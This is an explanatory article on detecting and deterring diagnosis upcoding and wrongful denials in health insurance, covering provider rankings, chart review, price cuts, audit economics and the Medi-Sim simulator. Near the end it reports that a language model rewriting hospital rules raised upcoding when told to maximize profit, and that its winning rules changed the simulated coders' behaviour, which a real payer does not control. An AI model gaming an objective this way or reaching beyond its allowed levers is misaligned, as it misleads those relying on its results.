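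The payer can't work out λ from the reported rate alone, because it has one equation and two unknowns, λ and the true rate. A's λ would be 1/(2 × 0.10) = 5 if none of its patients had the condition and infinite if all of its reported diagnoses were true, so the payer learns only that A's λ is at least 5. By the same calculation, B's is at least 3.66. If the payer ranked the two by these minimums, it would accuse B again. Chang and colleagues prove that the payer can't narrow the range without knowing more about the true rate.

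They also prove that the payer could put the two in the right order if it knew what each would report for the same patients:

| | For A's patients (5% have the condition) | For B's patients (12% have it) |
|---|---|---|
| A would report | 10.0% | 17.0% |
| B would report | 6.7% | 13.7% |

A reports more in both columns. But the payer observes only A's reports on A's patients and B's reports on B's, so it has to estimate the other two numbers. The method does this in four steps:

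1. Fit a model that predicts whether a patient receives the diagnosis, based on the patient's characteristics and the provider's identity.
2. Take A's patients and predict their diagnosis rate twice, once with A as the provider and once with B.
3. Do the same for B's patients, and average the two differences between A and B.
4. Repeat this for every pair of providers and sort them into a ranking.

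The ranking is correct only if all providers face the same payment formula and the same kind of costs, and if similar patients could have gone to any of them. The recorded characteristics must also capture every difference in health that affects both the choice of provider and the diagnosis. The method can adjust for sicker patients, at least where the data describe them well, but it can't distinguish better records from gaming. It counts any remaining difference as gaming, so a hospital that finds real diabetes its neighbors miss would rank as an aggressive gamer.

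### How well does the ranking work?

Chang and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data, where they knew which providers gamed the most. They created 20 providers with 500 patients each and gave the worst gamers the healthiest patients. With seven audits, the best version of the method caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average. An anomaly detector, which looks for unusual cases, caught 52%, and picking seven providers at random would catch 35%. When patient groups differed most, ranking providers by reported rates did worse than chance.

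When all providers had similar patients, the advantage disappeared and the anomaly detector did slightly better. The synthetic data were also designed to meet the method's main assumptions, so 86% is closer to a best case than to a forecast of how the method would perform on real data.

The researchers then applied the method to 37,893 people in traditional Medicare, treating each state as a single provider and comparing rates of uncomplicated diabetes. Nobody knows which states game most, so they checked the ranking against 104 state statistics. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, but only one of the five was statistically significant. With 104 comparisons, about five would be significant by chance. Uncomplicated diabetes is also an odd choice, because an aggressive coder has reason to record complications instead.

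In September 2026, a larger test by Chang, Qiu and colleagues, *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage*, ranked 427 private Medicare contracts on their 2019 claims. It used 128,455 people who had been in traditional Medicare in 2018 and switched to a private plan in 2019, so the private insurers couldn't have inflated their earlier diagnoses. The researchers compared contracts only within areas that offered the same choices, then combined the local results into a national ranking, much as chess ratings cover players who have never played each other.

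In the higher-ranked contracts, patients with a given diagnosis were less likely to receive a relevant drug or procedure. The difference was largest for chronic lung disease, at about 1.1 percentage points for each tenth of the ranking, or nearly 10 points from top to bottom. Diabetes with complications showed a difference of only about 1 point from top to bottom. This is some evidence that the top contracts report more doubtful diagnoses, although they may also find more real but mild cases.

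The contracts' ranks are imprecise, partly because the median contract had only 49 switchers. When the researchers resampled the data, the middle half of a typical contract's ranks covered between 41 and 112 of the 427 places. They kept the contracts anonymous and wrote that a high rank isn't definitive evidence of improper reporting.

Even a rough ranking of contracts could make audits more productive. In a simulation, auditing the top tenth of contracts found 83.6% of the misreporting, compared with 10% for random audits, even though the ranking put only 65% to 70% of pairs in the right order. But the misreporting rate in that scenario averaged 10% with a variance of 6% (a standard deviation of about 24 points), so a few contracts were responsible for most of the misreporting. When misreporting was common and more evenly spread, auditing the top tenth found less than 20% of it. The researchers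 consider the first scenario more realistic because most diagnoses are rare, but rare diagnoses could still be misreported at similar rates across contracts.

Anomaly detectors can help find extreme cases. Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu (2025), in *Can Machine Learning Target Health Care Fraud?*, use one to look for hospitals that overbill Medicare. Justice Department press releases had named 21 of the top 50 hospitals on the list in an earlier version, *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection* (2022), compared with 1 in 20 hospitals nationally. The other 29 may include hospitals whose fraud nobody has caught, or hospitals that are unusual for good reasons. If most hospitals adopted the same aggressive coding, none of them would stand out.

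### Four other tests

Payers and researchers also use simpler comparisons, which go wrong in different ways:

| Test | Can mistake for gaming | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Discordance between codes and treatment | Real but mild illness | Upcoding backed by unneeded treatment |
| Blinded chart review | Honest differences in coding | False or one-sided records |
| Comparison across payers | Poor records under the other payer | Upcoding of every payer's patients |
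| Before and after a tool is adopted | Real diagnoses that staff used to overlook | Upcoding that began before the tool |

### Does the diagnosis have consequences?

Discordance is a rise in coded severity without a matching rise in treatment, as when Blue Cross insurers found more anemia after childbirth but few extra transfusions. The result depends on which treatment the researchers count. In RACmonitor's critique, Cheryl Ericson, a nurse and coding specialist, notes that doctors first treat heavy bleeding after birth with fluids and drugs that contract the womb. But she accepts that some consulting companies have pushed the limits of the diagnosis. Wennberg and colleagues write that their analysis isn't meant as a judgment of clinical appropriateness or intent in specific cases.

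Providers also partly control treatment. A hospital could pass a discordance test that counts iron infusions by giving an unnecessary infusion to a patient with a doubtful anemia diagnosis, but the infusion would put the patient at some risk.

Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, use deaths instead, which an insurer can't change by adding a code. Suppose a disease raises the risk of dying within a year from 5% to 25%, a difference of 20 percentage points. At one insurer, patients with the code die only 15 points more often than similar patients without it. Some of the coded patients must then have the lower risk, and if every missing death reflects a false code:

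share of false codes = (20 − 15) / 20 = 25%

The full method adjusts for age, sex and earlier diagnoses, and estimates the disease's normal effect from traditional Medicare data. The researchers checked it on diagnoses that don't affect insurers' payments, which insurers have no reason to falsify. The estimated share of false codes wasn't significantly different from zero for two such diagnoses, but it was significantly above zero for two that raised payments. One of those two was malnutrition, which Medicare later dropped from the payment formula. For the other, the researchers also estimated the share separately for five insurers and found it was significantly above zero for two of them.

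This is a stronger test than comparing diagnosis rates, but it can still mistake better records for gaming. An insurer that screens its members may find the disease earlier, when it is less deadly. Those diagnoses are true, but the method would count some of them as false because it assumes that the disease is equally dangerous in similar patients everywhere. The check on unpaid diagnoses doesn't fully solve this, since insurers have little reason to search for unpaid diagnoses, true or false. The method also needs a disease with a large effect on deaths, so it would be of little use for anemia after childbirth.

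### Reading charts without knowing whose they are

Reviewers can check patients' charts for evidence that doesn't appear on the claim. In a blinded review, the reviewer doesn't know which hospital wrote the chart, which codes it billed or how much money is at stake. The review should also include charts from ordinary hospitals for comparison. A Blue Cross plan found that fewer than 20% of one hospital system's anemia cases met clinical criteria, but it reported no such comparison. The finding would be weaker evidence of gaming if the same reviewer would have rejected half the cases at an average hospital.

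Reviewers also disagree with honest coders. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) compared two teams that had coded the same 110 outpatient notes. Of all the codes either team assigned, only 73% appeared on both lists. After clinical coders removed every code they considered indefensible, the overlap rose only to 77%. For one patient, the teams had no codes in common. They used different codes for the main complaint, and only one team listed quadriplegia, yet an auditor judged all four codes defensible.

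Shing and colleagues at Amazon call the systematic part of these differences coding style. When they described a data source's usual style to a language model, its score for matching the codes in one set of outpatient records rose from 29 to 55 out of 100. The same approach didn't help with hospital discharge records. Style includes whether a coder picks the lowest defensible visit level or the highest supportable one. A hospital could choose the highest supportable level every time because it pays more, and each code might survive review. Shing and colleagues don't try to explain where a style comes from.

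Reviewers also can't detect a false statement in the chart unless something else in the chart contradicts it. If an AI scribe drafted the note, they may need a recording of the visit to check it.

### The same patients under different payers

If a hospital codes similar patients differently depending on who pays, illness is an unlikely explanation. *Association of Medicare Enrollment With Increased Inpatient Coding Intensity* (2026) followed Florida patients who had hospital stays both shortly before and after turning 65, the age at which most Americans join Medicare. Their Medicare stays had 0.8 more diagnoses than their stays under commercial insurance, 1.0 more than under Medicaid and 2.0 more than when they were uninsured. The average stay had about 14 to 16 diagnoses.

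However, the Medicare stays came later, and patients collect diagnoses with each admission. The researchers adjusted for this but acknowledge that some of the effect may remain. Some patients may also have used a different hospital after 65. Longer diagnosis lists don't always raise the DRG payment.

The comparison also lacks a reliable baseline. Private insurers paid about 240% of Medicare's prices in 2019, according to Crespin and colleagues, so hospitals have reason to code private patients heavily too. Hospitals may not bother to list everything for uninsured patients, who often can't pay the bill.

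Coding habits can also spread from one payer's patients to another's. Dragan, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Insurance Mix and Diagnostic Coding Practices in New York State*, studied 359,311 Medicaid patients who had stayed at more than one hospital. The same patient received about one more diagnosis at a hospital where 40% of patients had private insurance than at one where 10% did. The difference also appeared among patients who arrived by ambulance, who had less chance to choose their hospital. This is probably because hospitals with many patients whose insurance pays well invest more in coding, then use the same staff and software for everyone. Comparing patients with different payers within such a hospital would therefore show little difference in coding, even if the hospital coded aggressively.

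Dragan and colleagues also found that the share of patients with at least one commonly upcoded condition, such as depression or nerve damage, was 2.5 percentage points higher at the hospitals with more private patients. They found no difference for conditions that are hard to upcode, such as epilepsy and multiple sclerosis. Upcoding would produce this pattern, but so would more careful records, because doctors are more likely to overlook depression than epilepsy.

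The same gap in recorded severity can support opposite conclusions. *Lower comorbidity scores and severity levels in Veterans Health Administration hospitals* compared veterans who had stays both inside and outside the government's hospital system for veterans in the same year. After adjustment, 22.1% of stays in veterans' hospitals were in the most severe DRG tier, compared with 35.3% of stays that Medicare paid for. The researchers concluded that the veterans' hospitals needed better documentation, but an insurer might suspect upcoding outside the system.

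### Before and after a new tool

To learn whether AI coding tools raise coded severity, researchers can compare how a hospital's codes change after it adopts one with how codes change at hospitals without one. They need to know when each hospital started using the tool. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* describes a review of hospitals where the hospital or a vendor had publicly disclosed its use of AI. But a press release can come months before most doctors get the tool. Hospitals that use AI without announcing it could also end up in the comparison group, which would make the effect look smaller.

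The study could also overstate the software's effect. A hospital may buy the software as part of a wider effort to increase revenue, along with new managers and new query forms, and the study would then attribute all of the growth to the software.

Payment changes have exact dates, which makes them easier to study. *Too Sick to be True?* examines how nursing homes changed their coding after Medicare announced that it would stop basing payment on therapy minutes. It looks at five conditions that are sensitive to documentation and compares for-profit with nonprofit homes.

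Even a perfect study of hospitals adopting coding software would measure only how much the codes changed. Heart failure codes would rise by the same amount whether the software found overlooked cases or added false ones. Checking diagnoses that don't affect payment would help a little. If only the diagnoses that affect payment rose, the hospital was probably using the software selectively, though the new codes could all be true. To check whether they were, researchers would have to review patient charts from before and after adoption without knowing which period each chart came from.

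### What a false accusation costs

Even a fairly good test can flag mostly innocent providers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 hospitals game heavily, and a test catches 40 of them but also flags 10% of the other 950. It flags 135 hospitals, and 95 of them (70%) have done nothing unusual. If the payer then reads their charts, those 95 hospitals lose some staff time, but if it cuts their payments automatically, they lose money they earned. The American Hospital Association says insurers often reverse automatic downcoding on appeal, although it has an interest in saying so and gives no figures.

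South Korea's review agency sometimes requires proof of treatment before it accepts a diagnosis. For fluid around the lungs, it may require evidence that doctors drained the fluid, even if the diagnosis is clinically established. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of a Metadata-Driven Rule Repository and Daily Screening System*, describe software that one hospital built to check its coding against the agency's criteria before submitting claims. In a year, the software flagged 576 cases, but the hospital's coders found errors in only 50 (8.7%). Among frequently denied diagnoses, they found 13 errors in 360 flagged cases. The coders were checking their own department's work and may have been lenient, but most of the flags could be right only if the coders had missed many errors.

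Shin and Hwang also describe "defensive down-coding," in which coders who have seen a diagnosis denied stop reporting it, even for patients who have it. The agency's decisions arrive 9 to 18 months after the patient leaves, so coders can't quickly learn what it will accept. A payer could take the resulting drop in diagnoses as proof that the earlier ones were false. The study doesn't measure how common down-coding is, but the number of hospitals in the payment program fell from 98 in 2018 to 80 in January 2026, which Shin and Hwang link to unpredictable reviews and denials.

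Chang and colleagues warn that people could use their 2024 method as a weapon, and that some providers lack the means to answer an accusation. They recommend "shadowing" studies before anyone relies on the method. In these studies, officials see its results but don't act on them, while existing audits continue. Zapzalka and colleagues have similar concerns and recommend assessing the method's impact on organizations with few resources.

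In a shadow test, a payer could rank its providers by suspected gaming, then have auditors who haven't seen the ranking review a random sample of charts from across the list. It could then check whether the top-ranked providers had more unsupported codes. The sample has to include low-ranked providers, because auditing only the top of the list would not reveal gaming that the ranking missed.

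## How should a claims system be designed when providers will adapt to it?

A payer should expect providers to record more severe illness once it pays more, and set its prices accordingly. It should also aim its audits at the codes most likely to be false, publish its coverage rules but keep its audit targets private, and let outsiders check its denials. Medicare has decades of experience with price cuts and audits. The evidence for the other measures is thinner, and some of it comes from a simulated hospital.

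### Cutting prices to offset heavier coding

A payer that expects heavier coding to add 5% to its bills can cut its base rate by about 5% and spend what it planned. It can do this without knowing which of the new codes are accurate or which hospitals added them, but it needs a good forecast and has to stick to it when hospitals object.

Medicare tried cutting prices ahead of an expected rise in payments in fiscal year 2008, when it replaced 538 diagnosis-related groups with 745 to introduce the current severity tiers. CMS (2007) cited MedPAC's observation that earlier cuts had consistently been smaller than the rise in payments that followed. For rehabilitation hospitals, CMS had corrected its prices only after several years, and Medicare never recovered what it overpaid in the meantime.

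This time CMS planned to cut rates by 1.2% in the first year and 1.8% in each of the next two. Hospitals thought the forecast was too high, and the American Hospital Association (2007) put the cuts at more than $20 billion over five years. Congress reduced the first two cuts to 0.6% and 0.9%. It also told CMS to compare the forecast with what hospitals did and recover any excess.

Coding changes had raised spending by 5.4%, more than even the original forecast, according to CMS's *MEDICARES FY 2011 HOSPITAL INPATIENT PROSPECTIVE PAYMENT SYSTEM FINAL RULE* (2010). CMS had planned to take back 4.8% over three years but had taken only 1.5%. It now needed a permanent cut of 3.9% to bring future payments down to the intended level, and a temporary cut of 5.8% to recover the excess from 2008 and 2009. It applied half of the temporary cut in fiscal year 2011 and, to soften the effect on hospitals,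 postponed the permanent cut, for which the law set no deadline. In a 2010 comment letter, MedPAC agreed that the new system and heavier coding had added $6.9 billion to payments in 2008 and 2009, and expected another $4.8 billion in overpayments in 2010.

Since 2020, Medicare has paid home health agencies for 30-day periods of care under a new formula, and Congress required CMS to predict how agencies would respond. CMS assumed that agencies would choose a better-paid main diagnosis, record more secondary diagnoses, and add a visit or two for patients whose visits fell just short of the number that triggers the full payment (CMS, 2026). Each year CMS compares these assumptions with what agencies did and adjusts the payment rate.

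CMS made the corrections slowly. It cut rates by 3.925% in 2023, 2.890% in 2024 and 1.975% in 2025, each time half of what it had calculated was necessary, according to CMS (2025). For 2026 it proposed another permanent cut of 4.059% but settled on 1.023%, according to IHA, a hospital association. Commenters had objected that changes after 2022 might have other causes, such as a new patient assessment form or the growth of Medicare Advantage, so CMS counted only the changes through 2022. The objection is reasonable, and it gets stronger the longer CMS waits, because every year brings more changes unrelated to the payment formula.

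CMS also calculated that it had overpaid agencies by $4.76 billion from 2020 to 2022. It expected its temporary cut for 2026 to recover about $460 million, and at that pace recovering the full amount would take more than ten years. *Final Home Health Rule Brings 2.4% Payment Increase, More Enrollment Measures* (Wolfson, 2026) reports that CMS set the temporary cut at 3.0% again for 2027 and added no permanent one. The temporary cut also applies to agencies that open in 2027, which received none of the overpayments.

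CMS had predicted extra visits for some patients, but its assumptions did not include fewer visits for the rest. It found that agencies have delivered less care each year since 2020, according to ASHA's *Medicare Issues 2027 Home Health Prospective Payment System Proposed Rule*.

Price cuts barely reduce the incentive to upcode. A 5.4% cut lowers the value of D62, the anemia code, only from $539 to $510. The same cut also applies to hospitals that never changed their coding.

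Medicare Advantage has this problem too, because CMS cuts every plan's risk scores by the same 5.9%. If one plan's scores are 3% too high and another's are 20% too high, the cut leaves the first plan's scores about 3% too low and the second's about 13% too high. MedPAC points out that CMS may impose a larger cut but has never gone beyond the legal minimum. A larger cut would push the more careful plan's scores even further below the correct level. MedPAC and CMS's leaders also disagree about the size of the coding gap, and by MedPAC's figures each percentage point is worth about $5.5 billion a year.

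Participants in the Peterson Health Technology Institute's workshop suggested narrower price cuts. A payer could lower the price of level 4 and 5 visits only for practices whose coding rises suddenly, and lower the price of selected DRGs where coding has grown. Practices whose coding stays the same would avoid the cut to visit prices, even if they were already billing too high when the payer started monitoring. But a practice that corrected years of undercoding all at once would have its visit prices cut. Practices could also learn to avoid the cut by raising their levels gradually.

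### Inputs that are harder to change

A payer can stop paying for the codes that are easiest to add instead of cutting every price. Medicare's new risk formula for private plans dropped many diagnosis codes. MedPAC estimates that this reduced the coding gap by 2.9 percentage points in each year from 2024 to 2026, or nearly 9 points in total, more than the uniform cut does. The new formula also narrowed the differences between plans. The money plans receive for extra benefits still reached a record high in 2026, so the change doesn't seem to have hurt members much so far.

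Merging categories goes further, because it removes the payment for adding a code. Suppose Medicare paid one price for deliveries in DRGs 806 and 807, and 30% of these mothers really had an ordinary complication. The price would be $4,714 with or without code D62. A hospital where no mother had a complication would gain $162 per delivery. A referral hospital where 60% did would lose an average of $162 per delivery and have a reason to send its hardest cases elsewhere.

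Medicare instead made its hospital payment categories finer in 2008, to shift money toward hospitals with costlier patients, according to MedPAC's letter. In 2018, CMS decided to pay a single price for office visits at levels 2 to 4 starting in 2021, but it abandoned the plan before it took effect.

A payer can also rely on facts that providers don't control, such as a patient's age, but these help only if they predict costs. Medicare's hospital prices depended partly on age until 1988, but age turned out to predict little of the cost of care.

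Laboratory results may be a better compromise. A payer could refuse to pay for D62 unless the mother's hemoglobin fell below a set level. But the hospital would still choose when to draw the blood, and a test taken soon after intravenous fluids can make anemia look worse because the fluids dilute the blood. A fixed limit would also create another payment threshold like the German birth-weight limits.

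Raising payment gradually instead of in large steps makes small changes to recorded data less profitable. In Germany, the payment for a newborn rose by more than €13,000 when the recorded birth weight fell just below 1,500 grams. If the tariff spread the same difference evenly over 250 grams, taking 20 grams off a baby's recorded weight would earn the hospital about €1,070. Midwives would have less reason to understate weights near the limit, although every baby's weight would affect the payment a little.

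Paying according to treatment makes false claims harder to defend, because billing for a transfusion that nobody gave is plainly fraud, but it can also lead providers to treat more, as nursing homes did when Medicare paid by minutes of therapy. If a payer required a transfusion before it paid for anemia, hospitals would have a reason to give needless transfusions, which would be worse than upcoding. Treatment records are more useful for deciding which claims to audit than for setting payment.

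### How much auditing is enough?

Suppose a false code earns a hospital an extra G dollars. Let p be the chance that the payer audits the claim, d the chance that the auditor recognizes the false code, and m the total amount the hospital must then pay, as a multiple of G. The expected profit is:

G − p × d × m × G = G × (1 − p × d × m)

Upcoding stops being profitable when p × d × m is at least 1, where p is the share of claims the payer audits, d is the share of false codes that auditors recognize in those claims, and m is the amount the hospital must repay for a detected false code, as a multiple of the extra money it received. If the hospital only has to return the extra money, m is 1, and audits remove the whole profit only if the payer checks every claim and never misses a false code. The table shows what is needed to remove the profit when auditors recognize 80% of false codes, using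 the code D62 (acute posthemorrhagic anemia) as the example.

| Audit method | Chance that a false code is covered | Multiple needed | Total payment per detected D62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random claims | 2% | 62.5 | $33,688 |
| Targeted claims | 40% | 3.1 | $1,684 |
| Random sample applied to all similar claims | 100% | 1.25 | $674 |

A multiple of 62.5 would be absurd for a code that might be an honest mistake. But a payer that can read 2% of its charts can reach the second row without reading more charts if it identifies the riskiest 5% of claims and reads the charts for 40% of them. The multiple of 3.1 in that row is close to the triple damages in the False Claims Act, although that law applies only when the provider knew the claim was false.

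If a payer audits only the riskiest 5% of claims, the other 95% go unchecked, and providers may work out which claims won't be audited. Using a tenth of the audits on randomly chosen claims lowers the targeted rate only to about 36% and raises the multiple to about 3.5. The payer can also use the random audits to check whether it is targeting the right claims.

In the table's last row, the auditor reads a random sample of one hospital's claims and applies the error rate to all its similar claims, so the hospital also pays for false codes on claims nobody has read. Medicare law generally limits this method to providers whose errors are frequent or persist after they have been taught the rule. The method also needs a sample large enough to give a reliable error rate.

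Auditors also reject true codes. If they reject 10% of the real D62 diagnoses they check, an honest hospital loses an expected $67 per diagnosis under any of the three methods. But under random audits, the loss comes as a rare bill for $33,688, which a large chain can absorb more easily than a rural hospital. If auditors rejected true codes as often as false ones, honest coding wouldn't pay either, and hospitals would have a reason to stop reporting real anemia.

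The formula makes Shi's evidence that Medicare's audits discouraged short admissions puzzling, since hospitals normally just had to return the payment. The audits probably worked partly because hospitals had to return all of it. If a hospital is paid $6,000 for an unnecessary stay that costs it $5,000, its profit is $1,000 and the repayment is six times that. A hospital that loses a dispute over D62 returns only the extra $539. Repayment alone should therefore discourage unnecessary admissions much more than upcoding.

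Auditing every claim would make p equal to 1, but it is expensive. In a letter, the American Hospital Association (2026) asks CMS to end a demonstration that reviews 100% of certain claims from rehabilitation hospitals. The association says reviewers approve a very high share of the claims, and that more than two years of reviews have led to no fraud referrals or prosecutions. It would prefer clearer guidance and targeted audits. The reviews could still be useful despite the high approval rate, because hospitals that expect a review may stop sending doubtful claims. CMS could test this by reviewing only a random share of the claims at some hospitals and seeing whether the error rate rises.

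CMS's 2025 home health rule offers Medicare suppliers of medical equipment an exemption from prior authorization if their approval rate is at least 90%. Contractors then check a sample of each exempt supplier's paid claims, and a supplier that falls below 90% in the sample loses the exemption. A small sample makes this check unreliable. With 20 claims, a supplier whose true rate is 85% would keep its exemption about 40% of the time.

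Participants at the Peterson institute's workshop discussed letting providers skip prior authorization in return for a lower price. On a $1,000 scan, a 3% discount would cost the provider $30, about what it spends on one round of authorization. The insurer would save that $30 plus its own $40 to $50 in review costs. But the offer would appeal most to providers that expect many refusals, and the institute cites estimates that authorization reduces medical and drug spending by as much as 5%. The insurer would still need to audit some scans.

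Better records would let the same staff audit more claims. The hospital association wants vendors of AI coding tools to keep the clinical evidence behind every suggested code. An auditor could then go straight to the hemoglobin results and the iron order instead of searching the whole chart. That wouldn't help if the evidence were false.

### What to publish and what to keep private

The case for openness is strongest for coverage rules, which determine what a plan will pay for. A patient can't properly contest a denial without knowing which standard she failed to meet. Vague rules also cause honest errors. Eye doctors, for example, misunderstood when they could bill for a visit along with an injection. If a rule is secret, nobody outside the insurer can tell whether it is being followed.

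The American Hospital Association wants insurers to base decisions on clear public criteria and never on "undisclosed or machine-determined rules." It cites the NAIC's survey of insurers, in which only 23% of plans told providers how and when they used AI. Participants in the Peterson institute's workshop suggested that plans also publish their policies in machine-readable form and explain what a provider should do after a refusal.

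Publishing a file of a plan's coverage rules would help both honest and dishonest providers. If a plan covers a back scan only after six weeks of physical therapy, a doctor's software could remind the doctor to ask about therapy, or it could insert a stock sentence saying the patient had tried it. Hiding the rule wouldn't prevent the stock sentence for long, because clinics would learn the requirement from their denials. The plan would do better to check its own records for the therapist's bills, and to ask for other proof when a patient paid privately.

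An insurer has good reason to keep its thresholds for choosing audits private, even though large groups may eventually guess them. If it announced that it reviews practices with more than 65% of their visits at level 4 or 5, a practice at 50% could safely move up to 64%. The insurer can still tell a provider which code it doubts and what evidence would settle the question. Regulators could inspect the selection model in confidence to check that it doesn't single out small practices because of chance variation. The method for random audits can be public, because knowing it doesn't reveal which claims will be chosen.

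Due process can also slow the recovery of money. The hospital association argues that Medicaid should suspend or take back payments only after the provider has had notice and a chance to respond. If the provider is an established hospital, the payer loses little by waiting. But a sham supplier could close and disappear with the money, so a payer needs some way to stop payments quickly and then hold a prompt hearing.

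### Testing a rule on simulated providers

A payer could look for unwanted responses to a rule before introducing it. Wang and colleagues built a simulated hospital, Medi-Sim, for this purpose and released it in May 2026. In the simulation, an administrator sets incentives, bonuses and capacity under a given level of auditing, and coders and care teams respond. The simulator records each patient's true condition, so the researchers can count every false code, which no real payer can do.

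A simulated coder that valued only money would stop upcoding under the same condition as in the audit formula. The researchers varied the chance of an audit from zero to 50%, averaging 30 runs at each setting. With equal weight on money and quality, the upcoding rate fell from 0.636 to 0.001. But the preference for easy patients more than doubled, because auditing codes did not make complicated patients profitable.

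Larger bonuses made the performance score a worse guide to health. The score rises with better health but falls with waiting, rejected patients and cost, so a team can lose points for treating complicated patients well. Even without bonuses, the correlation between the score and patients' true health was −0.447. The smallest bonus pool made it slightly less negative, but with the largest pool it was −0.839, so the hospital was increasingly rewarding the teams that did the least for their patients' health.

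In another test with balanced incentives, upcoding and rejections were fairly low, but teams delayed 29% of complicated patients and only 1% of simple ones. A payer that tracked only codes and rejections would have missed this harm and thought the rules were working.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model repeatedly rewrite the hospital's rules, keeping versions that scored well on a combination of funds and reputation, with penalties for upcoding and unsafe delays. People can read the resulting rules line by line, which they can't do with a neural network.

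| Rules | Upcoding rate | Rejection rate | Final funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking baseline | 0.758 | 0.068 | 7,288 |
| Best starting rules for the search | 0.000 | 0.058 | 5,446 |
| Best rules after the search | 0.000 | 0.033 | 5,481 |

The best rules the search found eliminated upcoding and kept about 75% of the baseline's funds. But the best starting rules had already eliminated upcoding, so the search mainly reduced rejections. The language model did not find rules this good when it had only a neutral starting point.

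A more serious problem is that the search could change the providers' behavior as well as the administrator's rules. The winning version subtracts 100 points from any coding option that exaggerates severity by more than a set amount, so the coder avoids those options. A real payer can't control how a hospital's coders make decisions, so the zero upcoding rate doesn't show that better payment rules would produce honest coding.

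Medi-Sim also isn't calibrated to any real hospital. It reproduces the direction of nine known patterns, such as more upcoding when coding pays more, but not their size. Its patients are synthetic, and its providers follow fixed formulas, so the simulation can't show a response that the researchers didn't think of. CMS's home health forecast had the same weakness.

A simulator of this kind can show a payer that a rule might have side effects, but it can't yet estimate their size. Researchers could fit it to one real episode, such as Medicare's audits of short stays, and test whether it predicts another, such as the discharges from long-term-care hospitals. A payer could also introduce a new rule in randomly chosen areas first. That would take longer than a simulation, but it would show how real providers adapt.

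### Checks on the payer

When Wang and colleagues set the search to maximize profit alone, the upcoding rate rose from 0.758 to 0.807. An insurer's own system can go wrong in a similar way if managers judge it by its savings, as the patients suing over nH Predict allege.

The audit formula also applies to wrongful denials. Appeals reversed roughly 9.6% of Medicare Advantage's prior authorization denials in 2023. An insurer that loses an appeal usually only has to cover the care, so it loses 1 times the cost of that care. If appeals reversed wrongful denials at the same rate, the insurer would have to lose about 10.4 times the cost of the care on each reversal before wrongful denials stopped saving it money. If people appealed half of all wrongful denials and always won, a multiple of 2 would be enough.

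Reviewing a random sample of denials would give a far better estimate of the error rate than appeals do. If independent doctors read 400 such denials and found 27% wrong, the true rate would probably be between 23% and 31%. The regulator should draw the sample so that the insurer can't leave out its worst cases. If the sample also included some approvals, and the doctors didn't know the original decisions, the review would also show whether the insurer approves care it shouldn't. The Peterson institute's participants suggested monitoring denials by type of service, which could show where a larger sample is worthwhile.

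The American Hospital Association wants an independent clinician with relevant expertise to review every clinical denial before the insurer issues it. This would protect patients sooner than reviewing a random sample of denials afterward, but it would cost much more. It would achieve little if the clinician saw only a diagnosis code and had a few seconds to decide. A random sample would still be needed to check the reviewers.

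Insurers shouldn't pay or promote reviewers according to how much care they deny, how many days they save or how closely stays match a forecast. This principle would rule out contracts like those in Medicare's WISeR program, which give contractors a share of the spending they avert. A flat fee per case removes the reward for denying but encourages haste, so the insurer could add a bonus for agreeing with a second doctor who reads a sample of the same cases without seeing the first decision. But changing reviewers' pay isn't enough, because an insurer that receives a fixed monthly sum still profits when it pays for less care.

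Someone other than the insurer should therefore also track what happens to patients, including whether they get home, walk again, return to the hospital or die. These results should prompt a review of the insurer's decisions but stay out of its bonus formula, or staff will start trying to improve the numbers themselves. For example, if patients whose coverage ended on day 20 return to the hospital more often than similar patients whose coverage continued to day 26, independent doctors should reread the day-20 denials, even if nobody appealed them.
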